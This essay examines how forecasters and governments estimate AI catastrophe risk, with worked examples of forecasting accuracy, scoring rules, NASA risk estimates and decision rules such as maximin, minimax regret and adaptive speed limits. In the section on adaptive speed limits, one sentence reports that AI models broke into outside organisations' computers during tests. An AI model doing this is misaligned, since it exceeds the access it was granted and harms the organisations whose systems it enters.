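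These large numbers depend on F and G predicting different events, so that luck affects each separately. If both answer the same questions, their forecasts are identical 99% of the time and most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 questions are then enough under either score, and only the 1,000 or so on which F and G disagree affect the comparison. Gross exaggeration takes even fewer questions to detect. Suppose G assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, which is enough to reject G's figure by the rule of three.

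The harder problem is finding 300 events that have enough in common with an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the announcement, because skill at predicting elections is not evidence of skill at predicting alien landings.

### Forecasts checked against events

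Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in green technology. For example, they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did.

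Narayanan and Kapoor had written that superforecasters' estimates deserve more trust than AI experts', if either group's deserve any. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the superforecasters did worse on AI. The results don't show whether people who expected slow progress also underestimated the danger, since participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which answers Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about combining forecasts, at least for short-range questions.

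People who worry about AI have not consistently exaggerated its progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines predictions by 421 people, three quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to extremely bad outcomes. They predicted a score of 40% on a very hard mathematics test, and the best model scored 40.7%. They also expected the combined annual revenue of three leading AI companies to be $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion.

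Narayanan himself helped to write Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which introduced a regular survey of 339 experts. This fits his essay's support for forecasting milestones such as economic effects. The median expert saw a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is written in Lean, so a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One early success doesn't show that 60% was too low, but the panel does seem to have underestimated progress in software. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute,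 2026) reports that in the spring experts predicted AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the same panel estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table compares the panel's estimates with the tournament's and with those from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The last row comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), in which researchers asked chatbots and similar models the 2023 survey question.

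| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if AI progresses slowly, 10% if rapidly |
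| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date given | 10% |

The models' estimates varied far less than people's do, with nine tenths of the models giving figures between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because the models learned from much the same text.

Estimates also depend heavily on the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance each, and the other six more than 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 90%. They overlap, so the combined chance should be lower,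 but the figure for "dangerous capabilities" alone was 21.5%. But the expert panel gave at most a one-in-four chance by 2031 to an AI event that causes only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

Part of the difference may arise because Saeri and colleagues counted harms such as the collapse of democracy, which the panel's question did not cover. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. If a ministry used only one of these surveys, its view of the next five years could depend heavily on which one it chose.

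### Doubts about low estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to report higher probabilities. The score also rewards them for reporting the mean of their range instead of the median. A forecaster who considers 0.001%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible has a median of 0.1% but a mean of almost 3.4%.

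For a budget, though, the mean is the right figure. If the three probabilities are equally plausible and the loss is €100 billion, the expected loss is the average of €1 million, €100 million and €10 billion, or about €3.4 billion. The median is only €100 million, which leaves out most of the expected loss.

They accept that some forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside. In their view, the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, and those people rely on high estimates. They end the essay by recommending that governments reject restrictions on AI development, because they think such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. They want governments instead to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible", and to become quicker to respond to new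 evidence.

A reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why policies shouldn't have to be helpful if the risk is high.

The reader's second point is the stronger one. Requiring a policy to be useful even when the risk is negligible rules out every policy that helps only when the risk is real, such as stockpiling a vaccine that is useless outside a pandemic. The burden-of-proof argument is reasonable for a ban on AI research, but the ministry is dividing money it will spend anyway. Moving €1 million from flood defence to AI safety restricts nobody's freedom, and leaving it in flood defence could also be a mistake.

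### What an explicit number adds

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in policy in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that "negligible" is already a claim about probability, but a vague one that readers will interpret differently. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have a number in mind themselves. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist for putting the risk at 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a limit of around 0.015%.

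Numbers can also make inconsistencies easier to spot, as an example of Hickman's shows, perhaps by accident. A sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if AI helped attackers shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic thinks such an attack has a 1% chance. These figures can't all be right, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman describes the increase as tenfold, so she may have meant the sceptic to start at one in 10,000, which would be consistent. If the sceptic had said only that the risk was "negligible" and would become "worrying" after an attack, nobody could have found the mistake.

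The sceptic's opponent in the example puts the risk at 10%, thinks the attack 80% likely, and would raise the risk estimate only to 10.2% if it happened. So the two know in advance that they disagree about the attack, and can watch for it. Hickman also values seeing forecasts change. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure reached 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence for the value of forecasting wars, which have happened often, but much weaker evidence for the value of forecasting extinction.

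Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem for both sides. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and were certain that engineers could divert it. The chance of disaster would be almost zero, but someone would still need to pay the engineers. A government therefore needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. This is *d* in the break-even formula, and an estimate of the total risk gives only an upper limit on it.

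Forecasts under different assumptions come closer to what the ministry needs. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to assume that governments and companies took practical precautions, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. This suggests the experts think precautions would help a good deal, but it doesn't show what any particular precaution would achieve or cost.

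### "Nontrivial" probabilities

Some people avoid defending a particular figure by saying that the probability is at least "nontrivial" and that the stakes are high enough for the risk to matter anyway. Chappell, for example, had written that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to this way of arguing. He is criticizing people who think that protecting the distant future should be a top priority. Their largest estimates of its value often assume that the risk of extinction is very high this century, will soon fall at least ten-thousandfold, and will then stay low for a million years or more. Without that fall, humanity would probably die out before long anyway, so preventing one catastrophe would gain much less.

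Thorstad answers that anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes. In one of his examples, everybody who ever lives will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed stories about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because no two of them can come true together. Even if we grant each assumption in an argument a 1% chance, a conclusion that depends on six independent assumptions has a probability of one in a trillion.

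In the comments on a copy of the post, Chappell says that Thorstad misread him. He says the 1% was an illustration, and his point was that an idea can matter even if it is probably false, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down. He adds that Thorstad can't treat his own low starting point as the default and leave all the arguing to the other side. Another commenter, David Mathers, thinks the carols are a poor comparison because they are far more specific than a fall in extinction risk, and because people want to survive and so have a lasting reason to reduce that risk. Thorstad replies that his academic readers already know that unlikely events can matter. He gives no probabilities of his own because he doesn't think his arguments are strong enough to support any.

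I think "nontrivial" needs an argument, as Thorstad says, and so does "negligible", as Chappell says. The ministry counts only its own citizens, so it can ignore the next million years, but it still needs a more precise estimate than either word gives. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggest at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. If each million dollars contributes equally, that is 1 in 100 million per million dollars. If a euro is worth about a dollar, this falls just short of the 1.5 in 100 million that would justify moving the ministry's €1 million out of flood defence. An estimate twice as high would reverse the decision. The United States has 34 times as many people to protect, so the same estimate would be well above its break-even point.

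### NASA and the Space Shuttle

NASA tried doing without probability estimates. Trudy Bell and Karl Esch reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 1989 that, early in the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home safely as below 5%. They wrote that NASA's head feared publishing the figure would do irreparable harm, and the agency turned away from such calculations. NASA's own guide to risk assessment includes a similar story, but introduces it as a legend. For decades afterwards, NASA's engineers mainly listed the ways each part could fail and how serious each failure would be.

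If General Electric did give that figure, it was far too pessimistic. Six of the seven missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded, and all seven crews came home. If each mission had a 5% chance of success, the odds against at least six succeeding would be about 10 million to one. Engineers kept improving the spacecraft after the calculation, but a government that had relied on it would probably have cancelled the programme.

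The Shuttle shows the opposite mistake. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 *Challenger* explosion. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for over 270 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman compared that estimate with the record of earlier rockets, of which 121 out of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought special care might bring the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

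NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. Using the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, the chance was 39%. Around the end of the programme, a NASA study used what engineers had since learned about the Shuttle's weaknesses to estimate that the risk had been about 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end. So the engineers may also have been too optimistic about the early flights, though much less so than their managers.

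After NASA turned away from calculation, its managers still had a probability estimate, and it was wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. Feynman could show that the estimate was implausible by comparing it with thousands of rocket launches. The ministry can make the same kind of check on a claim that an AI system wrongly refuses 1 benefit application in 100,000. It has no similar record for checking a claim about extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger there.

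### Belief and plausibility

An estimate would be less misleading if it also showed how much evidence lay behind it. Lohn proposes replacing the single probability with three numbers that add up to one: the weight of evidence for a catastrophe (*C*), the weight of evidence against it (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). "Belief" in the catastrophe is *C*, and its "plausibility" is everything except the evidence against it:

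plausibility = 1 − *N* = *C* + *I*.

For Lohn's partly seen die, *C* = 1/6 (the star), *N* = 2/6 (the two blanks) and *I* = 3/6 (the unseen faces), so the belief in a star is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6. To get a single probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and compares only the evidence on each side:

*p* = *C*/(*C* + *N*) = (1/6)/(3/6) = 1/3.

Two people can therefore give the same probability for very different reasons. Someone with *C* = 0.25, *N* = 0.75 and *I* = 0 puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks there is nothing left to learn. Someone with *C* = 0.001, *N* = 0.003 and *I* = 0.996 also gets 25%, but has almost no evidence either way and considers a catastrophe 99.7% plausible. Research is likely to be worth much more to the second person.

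People who give very different probabilities can also agree about part of the evidence. Lohn notes that the sceptics at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25% could both have a belief of 0.0005. The sceptics would then have much more evidence against a catastrophe (*N* = 0.4995, compared with 0.0015), and the two sides should discuss that evidence. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked them for these numbers, and Lohn thinks the two groups probably disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe as well. He advises officials to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

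The method has serious limits, several of which Lohn admits. Experts still have to make up the numbers, and they have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability. Converting the three numbers back into one is also partly arbitrary. Another common method, which divides the ignorance equally between the possible outcomes, gives the die a 5/12 chance of landing on a star instead of 1/3 and changes the nearly ignorant person's 25% to almost 50%.

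Combining several experts causes more trouble. Suppose one has a belief of 0.15 in a catastrophe and another has 0.20, and both count everything else as ignorance. If their evidence is independent, the combined belief is

1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32.

If both experts instead count everything else as evidence against a catastrophe, the standard formula, Dempster's rule, gives a combined belief of only 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance, and gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. The assumption that the experts are independent matters even more. If we took the 241 language models, gave each a belief of 0.10 and counted the rest as ignorance, the first calculation would give a belief of almost 1 in a catastrophe. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a formula that works more like an average.

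Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts disagree strongly. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh imagined two doctors. One is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Combining their opinions with the rule makes a tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible.

The ministry can see from belief and plausibility that its experts know very little, which it couldn't see from a figure of 25%. But these two numbers don't determine how much it should spend. If a catastrophe costing €1 trillion has a belief of 0.001 and a plausibility of 0.997, and the ministry treats these as the lowest and highest probabilities, the expected loss is anywhere between €1 billion and €997 billion.

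## Which decision rules work when only a range is known?

The ministry can't work out how much to spend if all it knows is that the expected loss is between €1 billion and €997 billion. Decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing with only a range of probabilities, or with no probabilities, and an invented example shows how these rules differ. A regulator has to decide what to do about a new AI system that is either benign or harmful. It can allow a full release, allow a restricted release to a limited group of users, or delay. The table shows the result of each choice in billions of dollars.

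| Option | If the system is benign | If the system is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | +100 | −1,000 |
| Restricted release | +60 | −200 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 |

Delay is worth zero either way because the example assumes, to begin with, that waiting costs nothing and teaches nobody anything.

### Rules that use no probabilities

The worst outcomes of the three options are −1,000, −200 and 0, so a regulator who follows maximin delays. Maximin is flawed because it does not account for what the regulator gives up. Even if a restricted release could lose at most $1 million, the regulator would still delay and give up a possible gain of $60 billion.

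Minimax regret takes missed gains into account. An option's regret is the gap between its result and the best result any option would have given in the same circumstances. If the system is benign, full release is best, so restricted release has a regret of 40 and delay has a regret of 100. If it is harmful, delay is best, so full release has a regret of 1,000 and restricted release has a regret of 200. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again delay, at 100.

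An odd defect of this rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose someone proposes a subsidised release that would gain $220 billion if the system is benign and lose $5 trillion if it is harmful. Its largest regret is $5 trillion, so the regulator rejects it. But the proposal raises the largest regret of delay from $100 billion to $220 billion, while that of restricted release stays at $200 billion. The regulator therefore switches from delay to restricted release, although the possible outcomes of both are unchanged.

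A third rule treats every possibility as equally likely. With a 50% chance of harm, full release has an expected value of −$450 billion, restricted release −$70 billion and delay zero, so the regulator delays again. Sunstein calls this rule arbitrary, since people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think them equal. The answer also depends on how the regulator lists the possibilities. If it splits "benign" into four cases, according to which industry adopts the system first, there are five possibilities and only one is harmful. The assumed chance of harm falls to 20%, and restricted release becomes the best option, with an expected value of $8 billion.

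The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested averaging each option's best and worst outcomes, weighted by the decision-maker's optimism. Here the regulator would delay unless it put more than 77% of the weight on the best outcome, and would allow a full release only above 95%. The weight is used in the calculation like a probability that the system is benign, but it is based on the regulator's temperament, not on evidence about the system.

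### What a range of 1% to 10% changes

Now suppose the regulator faces bounded uncertainty, with evidence that the probability of harm, *p*, lies between 1% and 10%. The expected value of full release, in billions of dollars, is

100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*,

and the expected value of restricted release is

60(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 60 − 260*p*.

Maximin, minimax regret and the rule of equal probabilities each have a version for ranges. Maximin for ranges compares each option's lowest expected value in the range. Minimax regret for ranges uses expected values instead of outcomes, so an option's expected regret at a given *p* is how far its expected value falls below the best option's at that *p*.

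| Option | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 10% | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 89 | −10 | 44 |
| Restricted release | 57.4 | 34 | 31.6 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 89 |

Restricted release has the best worst case, at $34 billion, and the smallest maximum regret, at $31.6 billion. It is also the best choice if the regulator treats every value in the range as equally likely, because at the average of 5.5% it is worth $45.7 billion and full release is worth $39.5 billion. Delay is not the best choice anywhere in the range.

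The top of the range is ten times its bottom, but the range still changes the answer because it excludes the high probabilities at which delay would be right. Restricted release is better than delay whenever *p* is below 60/260, or about 23%, so a regulator who could establish only that *p* is below 23% would have a reason not to delay. Full release is better than restricted release only when 840*p* is less than 40, so *p* must be below about 4.8%. Further research is therefore useful if it might show whether *p* is above or below 4.8%, but finding out whether it is 7% or 9% would not change the decision.

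The answer depends just as much on the assumed losses. If both losses are ten times as large, harm costs $10 trillion after a full release and $2 trillion after a restricted one. The expected value of restricted release then falls from $39.4 billion at a 1% chance of harm to −$146 billion at 10%, and that of full release falls from −$1 billion to −$910 billion. A regulator who compares either the worst expected values or regrets goes back to choosing delay.

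The two rules disagree between these cases. A regulator who looks at the worst expected value switches to delay once the losses are 2.7 times the original ones, while one who looks at regret switches only at about 5.2 times. At four times, restricted release could be worth from $51 billion to −$26 billion. The first regulator delays to avoid the possible −$26 billion. The second allows a restricted release because they also consider that full release would be worth $59 billion at 1%, more than twice the possible $26 billion loss.

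The bound of 10% would not help if a restricted release of a harmful system could end humanity. If the regulator counts extinction as a loss of $80 quadrillion, delay is better at any probability above about 1 in 1.3 million. To justify the restricted release, the regulator would need a bound more than 100,000 times tighter, or a good reason to think that delay has risks of its own.

### Break-even analysis for regulators

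Sunstein recommends that regulators who know only the range of possible benefits compare that range with the known costs. Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million, and its benefits are known only to lie between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulator should adopt the rule, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Or suppose a technology such as fracking, or some use of AI, does $500 million of harm and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. Banning it would be a mistake for the same reason.

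The method works when one option is better than another throughout the range, as restricted release is better than delay between 1% and 10%. It doesn't show that the option is the best available. The regulator can't use it to choose between restricted and full release, because which of them is better changes at 4.8%.

Sunstein also gives cases in which the method fails. A technology might have benefits of $900 million and a wide variety of exceptionally serious harms, none with a known probability, or its costs and benefits might each lie anywhere from zero to $900 billion. He turns to maximin for such cases, with reservations.

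### When maximin makes sense

The best-known defence of maximin comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He argued that they would concentrate on the worst position anyone could end up in, but he did not think this was a good way to make decisions in general. By his account, it suits situations with three features:

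1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
2. The chooser cares very little about gaining more than maximin already guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should act against serious threats before it has proof of them. He imagined a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any probabilities, most people would take the second option, because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot. Gardiner thought climate change met all three conditions because nobody had reliable probabilities for the damage, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions.

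Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. Hopster, a philosopher at the University of Twente, writes that all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on this. The requirement is sensible, but it weakens Rawls's first condition because, as Sunstein observes, anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic can assign some probabilities. *There is no core to precaution* raises a different objection to Gardiner's argument, that no single rule can capture what people do when they are careful. Its example is navigation, where sailors rely on various precautions that nobody can rank from weak to strong.

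The regulator's decision fails at least one of the three conditions, because most governments care about a gain of $60 billion. Once the regulator knows that *p* is between 1% and 10%, the decision also fails the condition about probabilities. Gardiner's argument better fits precautions that give up almost nothing, such as disconnecting a test system from the internet.

Sunstein's first objection is that such cases are trivial. If people can remove an unknown chance of catastrophe for $1, they should obviously pay, and they don't need a theory to see that. Real precautions are usually expensive. He disputes Gardiner's claim about climate change because cutting emissions as fast as maximin requires would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty and unemployment. Eliminating every worst case from AI would likewise mean losing large gains in money, health and safety. In his 2020 article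 *Maximin*, Sunstein had also warned regulators not to forget "miracles", the improbable but enormous benefits that a new technology might bring.

Precautions can also create dangers. Suppose that delay would drive customers to a less careful foreign company, whose system could do $1 trillion of damage. Delay would then have a worst outcome of −1,000 instead of 0, and a regulator using maximin would choose a restricted release. A regulator who assumes that delay is safe, without asking what would happen during it, can therefore misapply maximin and choose an option with a worse worst outcome.

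Sunstein's strongest objection to maximin concerns a society that faces 20 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, along with dangers that are merely very bad, some with a 90% chance of happening. If the ministry could remove each possible catastrophe for €15 million, removing all 20 would use its entire €300 million and leave nothing for a flood that is almost certain to come. Strict maximin also fails to reward partial progress. If the 20 catastrophes are equally bad and the ministry can afford to remove only 19, the rule ranks removing 19 no higher than removing none, because the worst possible outcome stays the same.

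### The charge of infinite risk aversion

Economists raised another objection to Rawls, which Sunstein rejects. They said only people with infinite risk aversion, who would give up any gain to avoid any chance of a worse outcome, would follow maximin. Suppose option A has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. Option B has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours option B, which looks absurd.

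Sunstein answers that avoiding the terrible outcome looks absurd only because the example gives the probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty no probabilities are available, so nobody can say that a person who avoids that outcome is overreacting to a tiny chance. He concedes that the objection has some force under bounded uncertainty. If the probability of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, a regulator who insists on eliminating it whatever it costs is ignoring useful information.

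This defence succeeds but covers few cases, because Sunstein himself thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation and officials can usually name some range. In the release example, a regulator who knows that *p* is at most 10% and still follows plain maximin gives up between $34 billion and $57.4 billion in expected value.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is that people lack exact probabilities and assume unfavourable ones. The other is that they think bad outcomes deserve extra attention even when they know the probabilities. The economists direct their charge at people with the second reason, while Sunstein defends people with the first. A regulator that gains a usable bound has less reason to assume unfavourable probabilities, but may still think bad outcomes deserve extra attention.

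Sunstein suggests that regulators, instead of following a fixed rule, ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what they would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. Suppose that allowing a technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. Maximin requires a ban, but a government that can easily afford $10 million should allow the technology. Sunstein also mentions experiments in which people had to choose a principle for distributing income. Most wanted the highest average income, as long as everyone had a decent minimum.

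A regulator could treat risk in the same way, by excluding every option that might lose more than some limit and then choosing the option with the highest expected value from the rest. With a limit of $500 billion, it would exclude full release and allow a restricted release at any *p* below 23%. The limit is the weak point, because it excludes an option that could lose $501 billion, however improbable the loss, but not one that could lose $499 billion.

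### Waiting for better information

The discussion so far has assumed that the regulator learns nothing by waiting. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that waiting has additional value when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming. They considered the development of wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build there next year, but it can't restore the valley if it builds now and later learns that people valued it more undeveloped. Being able to decide later is valuable even to a government that isn't averse to risk.

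Suppose a year of study would show for certain whether the AI system is harmful. The regulator would then release it fully if it is benign and block it if it is harmful, for an expected value of $100(1 − *p*) billion. At *p* = 1% this is $99 billion, compared with $89 billion for the best immediate choice. At 10% it is $90 billion, compared with $34 billion. If waiting causes no losses, delay is now the best choice across the whole range, though it was never best when the regulator learned nothing from it.

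If waiting a year loses a tenth of the benefits, the regulator only just breaks even at 1%, where waiting is worth $89.1 billion, but is still far ahead at 10%. If the study would detect only half of harmful systems but never condemn a benign one, waiting a year without losing any benefits adds $5 billion at 1% and $10 billion at 10%. A study that the system could recognise and pass every time would add nothing. The case for waiting therefore depends on what the regulator will do with the year, because a pause without any tests has only drawbacks.

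Some information about a technology comes only from using it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, which means scaling up the technology to find out about it. Learning by doing is risky if nobody can undo the scaling, while learning by waiting postpones the benefits. They study a regulator overseeing a company that knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does, and that may gain more from success or suffer less from harm than society does.

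They prove that the regulator can do best by setting an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the technology's scale that changes as evidence arrives. The regulator works out the path it would follow if it ran the company itself, and forbids the company to go faster. The argument has two parts:

1. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case no policy can do better than the regulator's own path, so no policy can guarantee more than that path is worth.
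2. A company that goes slower than the cap must have a reason. Since it is less worried about harm than society is, a danger that makes it slow down is one that society would want it to avoid. The result is at least as good for society as the regulator's own path.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two economists, explains why a tax on development isn't enough. In the worst case, the company learns nothing for a while and then receives just enough reassurance to continue despite the tax, but a hard limit stops it.

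The guarantee holds whatever the company knows or wants, but it assumes an agreed starting probability that the technology is harmful. The regulator needs this probability to set the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where real limits should be and who should enforce them. They also write that the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests.

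### What delay costs

For years the United States government advised regulators that they could defer a decision while they gathered data, but that delay "will also have costs". Sunstein points out that regulators often can't calculate these costs because they lack the information they would be waiting for.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to postpone superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies and spreading power among more companies and countries. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that such a delay might also do harm. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone now alive will die of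 something if medicine doesn't improve. On many of his assumptions, even a high probability of catastrophe is worth accepting, and the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, and a catastrophe would kill everyone, then delaying it by a year saves lives on balance among people now alive only if the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The early years of safety research might well lower the risk that much, but later years might not.

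The calculation strongly favours speed because it assumes that superintelligence would end most deaths almost at once and ignores everyone not yet born. Bostrom counts only existing people too, and he warns in a note accompanying the paper that an overall judgement would need to consider other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls arguments for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A ministry that counts only its own living citizens can't dismiss Bostrom's reasoning so easily, but it can doubt the premise that superintelligence would quickly end most deaths, which is at least as uncertain as the risk.

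### Robust decision making

Sometimes experts disagree about how the world works, so no single range captures their uncertainty. Around 2000, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for such cases called robust decision making. Analysts look for an option that does acceptably under a wide variety of assumptions, rather than the best option under the most likely ones.

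In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) describe an early application to climate policy. David Robalino and Robert Lempert asked whether governments should combine carbon taxes with subsidies for energy-efficient technology.

1. They built a computer model in which many different people and firms decide what energy to use.
2. They chose three policies to compare, namely a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
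3. They set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, such as the effect of energy prices on growth, and used a search program to pick 1,611 combinations of values to stand for the rest.
4. They identified the five quantities that mattered most, varied those, and measured each policy's regret in every resulting future.
5. They searched the remaining combinations for futures in which their conclusion would fail.

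They found that the combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people had different preferences and either the new technology became cheaper with scale or people learned about it by adopting it. This is more useful to a minister than a single forecast because it shows which facts the choice depends on.

The method's supporters define a robust strategy as one with "small regret over a wide range of plausible futures". Mogensen and Thorstad note that the supporters don't say how small the regret must be. They also suspect that the method relies on hidden probabilities, since counting the futures in which a policy does well seems to treat those futures as equally likely.

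The release example shows how this could happen. Suppose the regulator accepts any expected regret up to $20 billion, and analysts consider ten futures in which the probability of harm is 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. Restricted release is acceptable in eight of these futures and full release in seven. If the analysts instead consider four futures, with probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, full release is acceptable in three and restricted release in only two. The analysts' choice of futures determines the result, even though nobody has assigned a probability to any future.

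Analysts can use minimax regret across futures instead of counting them, as some climate researchers do. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, judges that maximin is often too conservative for this purpose and describes minimax regret as an alternative. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over the uncertain numbers within each model but gives no probabilities to the competing models. It then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which involves faster cuts in emissions.

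Little work of this kind exists on AI policy. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 forum post, proposes testing AI policies against tens of thousands of simulated futures, and its writer knows of nobody doing this. The post compares ordinary planning to preparing for a board game by predicting the opponent's most likely moves, which is useless as soon as the opponent plays something else. A robust planner would test general strategies over a very large number of games, find out where they fail and prepare for those positions. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, have a similar aim but make a qualitative argument for it. They want the United States to favour measures that avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and that keep the country's later options open.

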